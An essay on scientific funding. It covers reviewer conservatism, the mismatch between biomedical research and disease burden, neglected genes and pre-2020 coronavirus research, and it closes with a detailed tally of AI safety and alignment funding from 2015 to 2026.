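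Suppose reviewers give an unpopular hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true, while a researcher who has thought about it for years gives it 60 per cent. Both give a more conventional hypothesis 50 per cent. In information theory, the surprise of a result is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability people gave it beforehand. For reviewers, the result's surprise is 3.32 bits if the unpopular hypothesis proves true and only 0.15 bits if it proves false.

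| | Unpopular hypothesis | Conventional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' probability that it is true | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Researcher's probability that it is true | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Surprise that reviewers expect | 0.47 | 1 |
| Surprise that the researcher expects reviewers to feel | 2.05 | 1 |

The reviewers expect (0.1 × 3.32) + (0.9 × 0.15) = 0.47 from the unpopular project, less than half what they expect from the conventional one, so they fund the conventional one. A researcher who expects a reward for surprising results would rather test the unpopular hypothesis. But most researchers need a grant before they can produce results, so they look for projects that will satisfy both sets of reviewers.

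Unlike the earlier worked example, this explanation of caution doesn't involve blame. The reviewers may also be right, in which case the unpopular hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance and the researcher is overconfident. Testing it is the better project only if its true chance is above about 27 per cent.

The model mainly covers risk that comes from disagreeing with the majority. It applies less to an experiment that everyone wants done but that may not work, since a broken instrument changes nobody's mind. Hughes fits the model fairly well, because it backs people with strong records and gives them time to produce results. NIH renewals fit less well, because panels can see what a scientist has already found, so a surprising result should help, yet the most disruptive tenth of grants did worse than average. Panels may meet too early to see which surprising results will hold up, and they also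 have to judge a plan for the next few years.

A funder could pay for completed work more often, rewarding results. That would suit established laboratories, which can pay for a risky project with other money. A young scientist with no reserves would still need someone willing to fund the work based on a proposal.

### Neglect of whole areas

None of the experiments on reviewers can show whether funders neglect a whole area, because they compare proposals within a competition whose subject has already been chosen. A panel could judge every proposal on kidney disease perfectly while no funder had issued a call for applications on another disease.

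The direct evidence is more limited and concerns how closely funding matches need. According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, Lixia Yao and colleagues (2015) found that previous allocations influenced American biomedical spending "far more" than current health needs did. The conditions that received the most excess attention in 2011 included kidney failure, several cancers and some heart diseases. This is consistent with the gap between spending and disease burden that Pierson and Millum described, and suggests that the gap persists because budgets tend to follow earlier ones.

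Budgets can persist in this way even if nobody is afraid of risk, because established fields have laboratories, trained staff and people who will complain about cuts. Some conditions that look overfunded may also be studied with better methods, and Yao's comparison doesn't show how much progress the same money would have produced elsewhere.

Researchers' own choices have a similar effect. Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) analysed more than two million papers and almost 300,000 patents covering over 30,000 molecules. Most researchers studied molecules that were already known to be important and closely related to one another, and their choices became more conservative over thirty years. Scientists who had won prizes or succeeded in other ways were more likely to have connected distantly related molecules. The study didn't observe funding decisions, so we can't tell whether researchers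 were avoiding projects with poor prospects or projects they thought nobody would fund.

### What would settle the question

Agencies already hold records that could show how reviewers treat risk. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay urged NIH to use its data on unfunded applications to check whether risky projects are also at a disadvantage in their first application for funding. The data wouldn't show whether the reviewers were right. They also wouldn't show how much reviewers on each panel disagreed, because NIH destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality.

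To find out whether caution is a mistake, a funder would have to support some proposals that it would normally reject. It could choose at random among those near the cut-off, record beforehand how risky and how novel each one is, and follow both the funded and the rejected proposals for ten years or more. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of safe projects and 3 per cent of risky ones led to a major discovery, researchers would need about 760 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only a very large agency, or several funders working together, could run a study of that size.

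Testing whether funders neglect whole areas would require randomizing before researchers submit proposals. A funder could list twenty areas that seem neglected, issue calls for proposals in ten chosen at random, and compare the number and quality of proposals in the two groups. If good proposals appeared only in the areas with calls, then the funder was partly responsible for the earlier lack of them.

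NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026, and its 2027 budget request includes proposed trials of golden tickets. According to Wang, the proposal has no plan to evaluate the outcomes. NSF could cheaply add one by recording which proposals would have won without a ticket and tracking the applicants it turned down.

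## What neglect has cost where it could be measured

To measure the cost of neglected research, we would have to compare our world with one in which somebody had funded it, and nobody has observed that other world. Even a complete record of rejected proposals couldn't show what the researchers would have found, or whether someone else would have found it a year later. We would also have to subtract whatever the money achieved where it was actually spent.

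Researchers have tried to get around this by hypothetically removing past grants, comparing research on diseases with the harm those diseases cause, looking for topics that scientists ignored for reasons unrelated to merit, and looking back at a subject that suddenly became important.

### Drugs and a smaller NIH

In 2025 Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what would have happened to new drugs if NIH's budget had been 40 per cent smaller, about the size of the cut the Trump administration wanted. They studied grants NIH had made, so they could see what came of the work.

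NIH ranks applications by priority. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* explains that the four economists used this ranking to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a smaller budget would have eliminated. They called these grants "at-risk" and looked for links to them in the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs (compact compounds, often taken as pills) that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

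| Link in the drug's patents | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| The patent acknowledges NIH support | 40 | 14 |
| The patent cites at least one paper that NIH funded | 331 | 286 |
| At least a quarter of the patent's citations are to at-risk research | – | 65 |

The 286 drugs are just over half of the total. They include Gleevec, which turned a deadly leukaemia into one that most patients survive. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* also names the HIV drug Truvada.

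But as the four economists acknowledge, a citation doesn't show that the research was necessary for the drug. A company may cite a paper because its chemists relied on it or because its lawyers wanted to describe the background. Even if the chemists did rely on it, another laboratory might have made the same discovery later with other money. Without the original funding, patients would then have waited a few more years for the drug, a serious loss but much smaller than never having it.

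Counting any drug with at least one citation to at-risk research also makes the count depend heavily on how many papers the drug's patents cite. Suppose a drug's patents cite 20 NIH-funded papers, and a budget cut would have eliminated a random tenth of all such papers. The chance of losing at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A cut of 10 per cent could therefore look nearly as destructive as one of 40 per cent. The count of 65 drugs, about 12 per cent of the total, is more informative because it includes only drugs that rely more heavily on at-risk research, though the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

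The Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) notes that the study also leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, as well as devices and surgical techniques. The study can't trace a discovery that led to a second discovery that led to a drug, and it doesn't count the scientists who would have left research for lack of a grant. So we can't treat 65 as either a minimum or a maximum.

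Of the 40 drugs whose patents acknowledge NIH support, 14 (35 per cent) acknowledge an at-risk grant. That is roughly what we would expect if at-risk grants, the bottom 40 per cent, were about as useful as the rest. Clancy reports in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team found no evidence that drugs linked to at-risk research were of lower quality. This fits the earlier evidence that proposals just below the cut-off are often worth funding.

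Economists can better estimate the effect of funding when NIH's rules happen to give one research area more money than an equally promising one. *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that each extra $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 more private patents. This measures what additional money produced, which is what we want to know about a missed grant, but patents vary enormously in value and many good results never lead to one.

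### Research and the burden of disease

Hypothetically removing grants works only for research that somebody funded. To find subjects that hardly anyone funded, researchers usually compare spending or the number of papers with need, measured in disability-adjusted life years. These add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighted by the severity of the illness.

Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues made the most extensive comparison in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (2025). They used a language model to match 8.6 million papers published from 1999 to 2021 with 16 groups of diseases, then compared each group's share of the papers with its share of the global disease burden. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of the papers than of the burden, while heart disease, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns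 had a smaller share.

The overall mismatch between research and disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019, mainly because infectious diseases declined in poorer regions. Researchers barely changed what they studied. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the trend with each disease's share of research fixed at its 1999 level, they got almost the same improvement. The improvement disappeared when they fixed the burden instead and let research change. Research did not follow burden even with a delay of up to ten years. Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow by about a third over the next two decades if research priorities stay the same.

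Diseases of poor countries get the least research relative to the burden they cause. Leiden Madtrics' *Why are global health needs unmet by research efforts?*, which uses older data from 2010 to 2014, reports ten times as much research per unit of burden on diseases that mainly affect rich countries, such as breast cancer, as on those found almost entirely in poorer ones, such as malaria. Drug companies have a commercial reason for this, but publicly funded research followed the same pattern. Depression and stroke, which are common everywhere, also got less research than their share of the burden, so patients' poverty can't be the only explanation.

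Diseases with a higher burden tend to get more NIH funding, but the two are only loosely related. *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health* cites a 1999 study in which burden explained 39 per cent of the variation in funding among diseases. Congress ordered a review, which recommended paying more attention to burden, but in 2006 burden explained only 33 per cent. Cabral and colleagues examined 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019 and adjusted for medical spending, the number of publications and who was affected. They found that 1 per cent more deaths was associated with 0.25 per cent more NIH funding. At that rate, a disease that kills ten times as many people as another would get only about 1.8 times as much money.

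The gap between a disease's share of burden and its share of research is an imperfect measure of neglect, because it ignores how tractable the disease is. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed something close to this measure, a "fair-share principle" under which each disease would receive research in proportion to the suffering it causes. Setting tractability aside, he estimated that many diseases of the poor get about a hundredth of their fair share.

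Victoria Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, accepts that the present distribution is unfair but shows why this rule would be a poor replacement. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37 per cent of the world's disease burden, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 per cent. If the problems were equally tractable, the rule would give them almost the same amount of research, though many people would think it more urgent to help someone dying of malaria than several people with sore backs. The rule also ignores how much a research programme costs for each unit of health it gains. Research on causes that contribute to many diseases, such as poor housing, can look unnecessary because the standard figures assign burden to diseases and give little weight to these causes.

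Research on one disease can also help people with another. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases* reports that melanoma received nearly four times the share of NIH's skin research money that its burden would justify. Doctors now treat many other cancers with immune therapies first used against melanoma, so cutting melanoma funding to that share might have harmed patients with lung cancer.

None of these comparisons measures the cost of neglect, because none includes how much difference more research would make. A tenfold gap is a good reason to look for promising projects that lack money, but it doesn't show that they exist. Some of the gap might be better addressed by improving the delivery of existing treatments than by doing more research.

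### Genes that almost nobody studies

Researchers lose little when they ignore a topic because it is unpromising, but the loss is likely to be larger when they ignore it for reasons unrelated to its promise. Human genes are a good place to look for such losses because only about 20,000 carry instructions for proteins, and large studies supply evidence of their importance that doesn't depend on how popular they are with researchers.

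In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) trained a program on 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene to predict how many papers researchers had written about it. The program predicted nearly as well with just 15 features. These included the gene's length and how much of its product appears in various tissues, which affected how easily scientists could study the gene with older methods. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match.

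Many scientists still study the genes that were convenient decades ago. The 16 per cent of genes that researchers had described by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Popular genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least popular ones.

NIH's spending followed the same pattern. Stoeger and colleagues predicted its spending on each gene from similar features and the dates when researchers first described related genes in other species, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding 3,176 known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Even NIH's grants for exploratory research, which require no preliminary data, showed the same imbalance.

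More than a quarter of the genes had never been the subject of a full paper. For 83 per cent of these, data already existed that could help someone start an experiment. For years, researchers did not follow up one gene with the second-strongest known genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. When they studied it, they found that it helps regulate the junctions between cells in tissue linings.

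Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that scientists drop understudied genes when they write up their results. They examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together, these studies had detected changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, most of them already well studied. Papers on less popular genes tended to get more citations, so the scientists can't have been avoiding a citation penalty.

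Funders are only partly responsible for this neglect, because researchers seem to abandon most of these genes before anyone writes a proposal, as with the rare diseases that attract no applications. A funder could still change that by calling for proposals on little-studied genes, but stricter or braver reviewers wouldn't help.

Little-studied genes may also be harder to study than Stoeger and colleagues suggest. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) that these genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active and confined to fewer tissues. Many standard experiments can't be done on a gene that has no counterpart in mice, for example. Difficulty therefore explains some of the neglect, but not why 44 per cent of the genes that an NIH programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's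 disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease, a figure that Richardson and colleagues cite from earlier work.

Nobody knows how many treatments research on these genes would have led to, so the studies identify likely neglect but don't measure what was lost. A funder could estimate the loss by choosing a hundred little-studied genes at random from those strongly linked to disease, paying for several years of work on each, and comparing the results with those from the same amount of work on popular genes.

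### Diseases with and without a lobby

Patients' groups also influence which diseases get money for research. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best found that activists protested against a weak early response to AIDS, and that AIDS eventually received more research funding than any other disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, advocates for other diseases then complained of getting fewer "dollars per death", and politicians pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to the number of deaths each disease causes.

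Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied how lobbying influenced NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Lobbying led Congress to add "soft earmarks" to the reports that accompany its spending bills, urging NIH to study particular diseases. NIH responded mainly by issuing special calls for proposals on those diseases. Grants for researchers' own ideas did not change in response. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at 3 to 15 per cent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

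In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat report that groups lobbied more for diseases with a greater burden, and that lobbying was more likely to go with a change in funding when the scientific opportunities were good. They concluded that lobbyists may give NIH useful information and don't necessarily distort its choices. The link between lobbying and funding therefore may not measure how much money was diverted from research with more merit to the best-organised patients.

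That is reassuring about diseases that have lobbyists but worrying about the rest. If an agency learns about good opportunities from lobbyists, it will miss similar ones in diseases whose patients are too few, too poor or too ill to organise. The study doesn't estimate how much those patients lose, but it does suggest that a funder can correct its omissions when outsiders complain about them.

### Coronaviruses before 2020

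Sometimes events show that a subject was more important than its funding suggested. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed about 800 people. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi's team in Texas later developed a SARS vaccine, tested it in animals and had a military laboratory make a batch. Politico's *How the feds missed their chance at a coronavirus vaccine* (2020) reports that they ran out of money before they could test it in people. By 2016, when Hotez was seeking investors or grants for human trials, SARS was a distant memory, according to Hot Air's *Scientists were close to a coronavirus vaccine years ago* (2020).

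Before COVID-19, American funding for coronavirus research came in bursts after outbreaks, much as voters reward relief more than preparedness. Quartz cites $51 million for the period after SARS. NIH's infectious-disease institute offered extra funding in 2013, soon after MERS, a second deadly coronavirus disease, appeared in Saudi Arabia. Companies did little on their own. Public Citizen's *Blind Spot* counts 16 active industry projects on coronaviruses just before the COVID-19 outbreak. Six had reached clinical trials, and all six depended on public money.

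Grants for coronavirus vaccines have since followed the same pattern. Fleming, Smith and colleagues mapped these grants from 2020 to 2025 and found that they surged, then shifted towards vaccines that would work against many coronaviruses, and then declined steeply, especially in the United States.

Spending a few million dollars on human trials of Hotez's vaccine in 2016 would have taught researchers something about the safety of coronavirus vaccines, which might have saved time in 2020. It's less clear that it would have spared the world much of the pandemic. The vaccine was designed for a different virus, and it might have failed in people, as many vaccines do after succeeding in animals.

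NIH had also funded more general vaccine research. *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Cleary and colleagues, 2021) found that NIH had spent $17.2 billion on published research into vaccine technologies before 2020, although its funding for vaccines against particular pandemic threats was inconsistent. Companies used those technologies to produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. General methods can help against any virus, so they may have been a better investment in 2016 than a vaccine for a disease that had disappeared. The harm from neglecting coronaviruses is therefore the extra delay that remained despite this work, and nobody has established whether that was weeks or many months. Because COVID-19 killed millions of people, even a few weeks could matter a great deal.

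### Areas that never mattered

We are discussing coronaviruses only because one of them caused a pandemic. By 2016 funders had also lost interest in many other subjects, mostly without visible consequences. Judging them by the coronavirus decision alone makes them seem more careless than they were.

The Good Science Project's list of once-rejected researchers includes Katalin Karikó, whom the University of Pennsylvania repeatedly demoted because she couldn't get NIH funding for work on messenger RNA, the molecule used in several COVID-19 vaccines. Her reviewers missed something important, but the list leaves out the proposals that reviewers were right to reject.

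For dangerous viruses, we can at least use a list that experts wrote beforehand. In 2018 the World Health Organization's research priorities included seven groups of diseases: SARS and MERS, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and Zika. Only the first group, the coronaviruses, caused a pandemic in the next few years, so experts had identified the danger in advance, but alongside six others.

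Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking vaccines for one group through early human trials costs $100 million. Each of the seven groups has a 2 per cent chance of causing a pandemic while the work is still useful, and the work would then save $50 billion. The expected benefit per group is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is ten times the cost, so a funder should pay for all seven. But if the risks are independent, the chance that no group causes a pandemic is 0.98⁷, or about 87 per cent. The $700 million programme would therefore probably look like a waste, even though funding it was an excellent decision.

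Counting the areas that never mattered therefore shows how much a funder would have had to spend to cover the one that did. It doesn't excuse dropping that one, and here the whole list would have been affordable. But funding a group is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a pandemic is above 0.2 per cent, and people who have lived through COVID-19 may find it hard to say honestly what chance they would have given in 2016.

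A reviewer could also reasonably have doubted that a vaccine against many coronaviruses was feasible, just as a sceptic could have doubted neural networks in 1990. United for Medical Research's *Vaccines that can protect against many coronaviruses could prevent another pandemic* describes three leading researchers who applied in 2017 for money to develop such a vaccine. At that time, nobody had proved that a vaccine could stop even one virus in the group that includes SARS and MERS.

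### Measuring neglect in alignment research

Some of these methods would work for alignment research. Researchers could trace which studies AI companies cite when they describe their safety techniques, find out who paid for them, and estimate which would not have been funded under a smaller budget. They could also follow the applicants whose grants the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold in 2023 and compare them with applicants who ranked slightly higher. The samples would be small, and companies don't publish everything they use. As with drug patents, a citation wouldn't show that a technique depended on the grant.

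Alignment researchers may choose questions because a suitable small model and a standard test are available, much as biologists chose genes that were easy to detect. The study of genes suggests that counting papers could reveal this habit. Showing that the unpopular questions deserved more attention would be harder, because alignment has nothing like the large genetic studies that link neglected genes to disease.

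Comparing funding with present harm would be misleading for alignment research, because the largest harm it aims to prevent, people losing control of highly capable AI systems, hasn't happened. By that standard, coronavirus vaccines deserved almost no money in 2016. A funder could instead estimate expected harm by multiplying the size of a catastrophe by its probability. But people who disagree about alignment give vastly different probabilities. If one person's estimate is a thousand times another's, their estimates of the harm from neglect will differ by the same factor, even if they use the same funding data.

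Waiting to see which neglected questions mattered can work for smaller failures, because people can investigate those failures afterwards. To avoid hindsight bias, funders would have to write down now which alignment questions they are leaving unfunded and how likely each is to matter by a given date. They could then count the questions that never mattered as well as the ones that did. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe that people couldn't recover from, because the measurement would come too late to guide funding.

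## How much money alignment research has had, 2015 to 2026

Nobody has counted funding for alignment research in the same way from 2015 to the present, so any long series has to combine counts from several sources. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* covers 2014 to 2017. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, covers 2019. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up the main funders' grants through 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the small-grants platform Manifund, continues the record to 1 November 2026.

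Almost all of these figures are for AI safety as a whole, which includes governance and training programmes as well as alignment.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by non-profits, universities and company teams |
| 2017 | $9.1 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Money from donors in the effective altruism movement |
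| 2022 | about $32 million | The FTX Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Open Philanthropy alone, from its public grant list |
| 2024 | $111 million | The main funders, by McAleese's count |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving alone, by its own count of commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2025 | $566 million | All the funders in Manifund's table |
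| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's forecast of its own commitments |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected giving by all the funders in Manifund's table |

Funding for alignment research has grown enormously by any count. But the definition of what counts changes from almost every estimate to the next, so dividing one figure by another can give a misleading growth rate.

### The early estimates

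About $5.7 million of the $9.1 million for 2017 was for technical research, including $2.1 million inside companies. Most of the rest was for strategy and outreach.

These are estimates of spending, which can differ greatly from giving. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. His gift was three times the field's estimated spending that year, because researchers spent the money over several years. AI Impacts warned that funding might drop sharply when the existing academic grants ended in 2018.

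The total for 2017 depends heavily on whether one gift counts as AI safety funding. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz put $30 million into OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, that year. Including the gift raises the year's total from $9 million to about $39 million. OpenAI said at the time that it was focused on safety, but the money also helped to build one of the companies now developing the most powerful AI systems.

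The 2019 figure covers donors in one movement and relies on Open Philanthropy's grant records. 80,000 Hours told readers to treat its estimates as extremely rough. The philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million, and the low end of that range is barely above the 2017 estimate.

### Windfalls and the FTX collapse

FTX's founders and staff set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million to Ought for a research tool called Elicit and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in all of 2023, so for half a year the field had a second donor of similar size.

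FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many recipients had to return donations they had received after 11 August, so McAleese leaves out everything after the start of August. He warns that even $32 million may be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it listed. Some people had left other jobs because of the new money, and they were now competing for roughly what had been available before. This helps explain why the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants had far more applicants in 2023 than they could fund.

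FLI received an even larger gift in 2021, cryptocurrency worth $665 million, but the gift has had much less visible effect on grants. McAleese leaves it out of his chart, where it would have made 2021 the biggest year on record until 2026. FLI's published grants for 2025 total only $7.08 million, according to Manifund. FLI also runs its own programmes, so the money isn't necessarily idle, but a gift to an organisation may take many years to reach researchers elsewhere.

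### What the grant lists miss

McAleese's table for 2024 gives $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy and $111.2 million for all the main funders together. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, says it alone committed $168 million that year. Its figure covers technical research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the community they work in). It can also include grants that were not public when McAleese did his count in January 2025. Replacing his figure for Open Philanthropy with Coefficient's own raises the 2024 total to about $216 million.

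McAleese may also have undercounted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. He found $19.9 million in grants for 2024 and counted $13.2 million of that as AI safety. The fund's chart now shows $41 million for all causes that year.

There are at least three totals for Coefficient's AI funding in 2025. The public list for its main AI fund shows $324.3 million, and Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund uses $409 million because it also counts grants from a second fund, which covers global catastrophic risks. Some of those grants may have little to do with AI.

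These lists also change after the year has ended. In two weeks of autumn 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient gave some grants a new date or category. More often the totals rise as funders publish old grants, so the most recent year tends to look too small. For this reason, *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) first reported that grantmaking connected with effective altruism had been falling since 2022, then withdrew the claim when fuller data contradicted it. A commenter there noted that Coefficient's public list might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

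In July 2026 Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund couldn't find this grant in the public list. The list also omitted more than $70 million for Redwood Research and the $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field. Together these three grants come to at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants for 2026 that were in the main list.

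Large grants also distort annual totals because they often cover several years. The Redwood grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, got $68 million for three. If Coefficient counts both in full when it commits the money, they add at least $138 million to its total for 2026 but only about $58 million a year to what the two organisations can spend. Part of the jump in 2026 therefore pays for work in 2027 and 2028. Open Philanthropy's total made a similar but smaller jump in 2021, when it gave an academic centre at Berkeley $11 million for five years.

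In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database to fill some of these gaps. *Announcing Trace* says the database tracked $2.8 billion in AI safety funding over more than two decades, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of that increase must come from older grants that Manifund hadn't yet found in August. Trace includes staff guesses, marked as such, for funders that don't report, and AI assigned most of the labels for each grant's purpose. The database is useful for finding out who funded an organisation, but the accuracy of its annual totals depends on those guesses.

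### The other funders in 2026

Manifund's table has 13 funders. The five smallest appear together below.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate from grants the foundation was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material that Longview has removed |
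| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |

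The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gives part of its money to others. Manifund doesn't think the double counting changes the overall picture.

Coefficient's share falls from about 72 per cent to 54 per cent, which suggests that the field now depends less on one source. But much of the fall comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of these grants by November. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent. Moskovitz also gives through other funders in the table, so the number of independent donors has grown more slowly than the number of funds.

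Forecasts for the smaller funders have changed greatly within months. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview, which Manifund calculated by doubling half a year's growth in a total on Longview's website. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million. The figure rose for Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started so that donors could share evaluators. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expected a first round of about $20 million, and the platform's website later listed about $45 million.

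The biggest surprise was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but in September recommended $63 million for 114 organisations. Part of the increase came from Moskovitz, who contributed $29 million alongside the fund's main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. But Tallinn's own $34 million already exceeded the top of the estimate.

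Mowshowitz has helped to choose the fund's grants several times, and his experience suggests that applicants improved. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he wrote that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024 and saw even more in 2025, many from organisations growing faster than the fund could support. He also said he did not have time to investigate all the promising ones seriously. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86 per cent of the fund's grants in 2025 went to AI, so not all of the fund's money counts as AI safety funding.

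### Money expected, committed and paid

Manifund compares money that funders gave in 2025 with money they expect to give in 2026. A funder may expect to give money, then commit it to a particular recipient, then pay it, often over several years. Coefficient's $1 billion was still partly a forecast in September, although it had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The amounts a funder announces, approves and pays out can differ widely. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million for all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites.

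Most of that money had nothing to do with alignment. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 community non-profits. The part that might support alignment is in an "AI resilience" programme, which also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under it, but Manifund's figure of $250 million for the year is still a guess.

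Recommended grants can also fall through. The total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round dropped by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the fund announced the results, and it withdrew at least one grant. The FTX collapse caused the same problem on a much larger scale.

### How much is for alignment itself

Nobody publishes an annual total for alignment research alone. In the 2017 estimate, technical research made up about 62 per cent of AI safety spending. Hazell has said that Coefficient's technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Those grants were roughly a quarter of Coefficient's total in 2024 and two fifths in 2025, so technical research seems to have grown faster than the rest.

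Technical research is still broader than alignment. It includes tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which can be valuable but don't make any model do what its developers intend. Redwood's work on AI control is harder to classify because its aim is to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. A strict definition of alignment would exclude much of this research.

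The three large 2026 grants missing from Coefficient's public list are clearly for technical work and total at least $240 million. Resolution's $160 million grant is the clearest case of alignment research, and it is more than Coefficient's whole technical team gave in 2025. We can't tell from this how much researchers spent on alignment in 2026, because Coefficient hasn't said how many years the money has to last.

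### Governments and companies

The largest public programme specifically for alignment is British. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution) to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Canadian and Australian governments also support the programme, as do companies and philanthropies, including some of the funders in Manifund's table.

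OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the gift created no new selection process and would pay for more projects that experts had already reviewed. This is good evidence of a funding gap, because reviewers liked more projects than the existing money could fund. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its gift as useful, but it would be odd for the institute to accept money for projects it thought were poor.

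In February 2026 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised a second round of grants that summer. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

American public money is harder to add up. NSF announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. A newer programme, AI Forge, which NSF runs with the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, offers American universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million to study how AI systems work internally or how to keep them under control. Manifund gives no total for the programme, so it isn't in the $1.85 billion.

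McAleese estimated funding for university research on AI safety at about $1 million a year, excluding work supported by effective altruism donors or special programmes. But his model's range was $220,000 to $64 million, depending mainly on how much ordinary computer science counts as safety research. People might disagree, for example, about whether to count a study of why image classifiers fail on unusual pictures.

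Spending inside AI companies may be the largest gap in the record. McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety research. He guessed the size of each team and multiplied it by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He thought Anthropic had between 10 and 40 safety researchers at that time.

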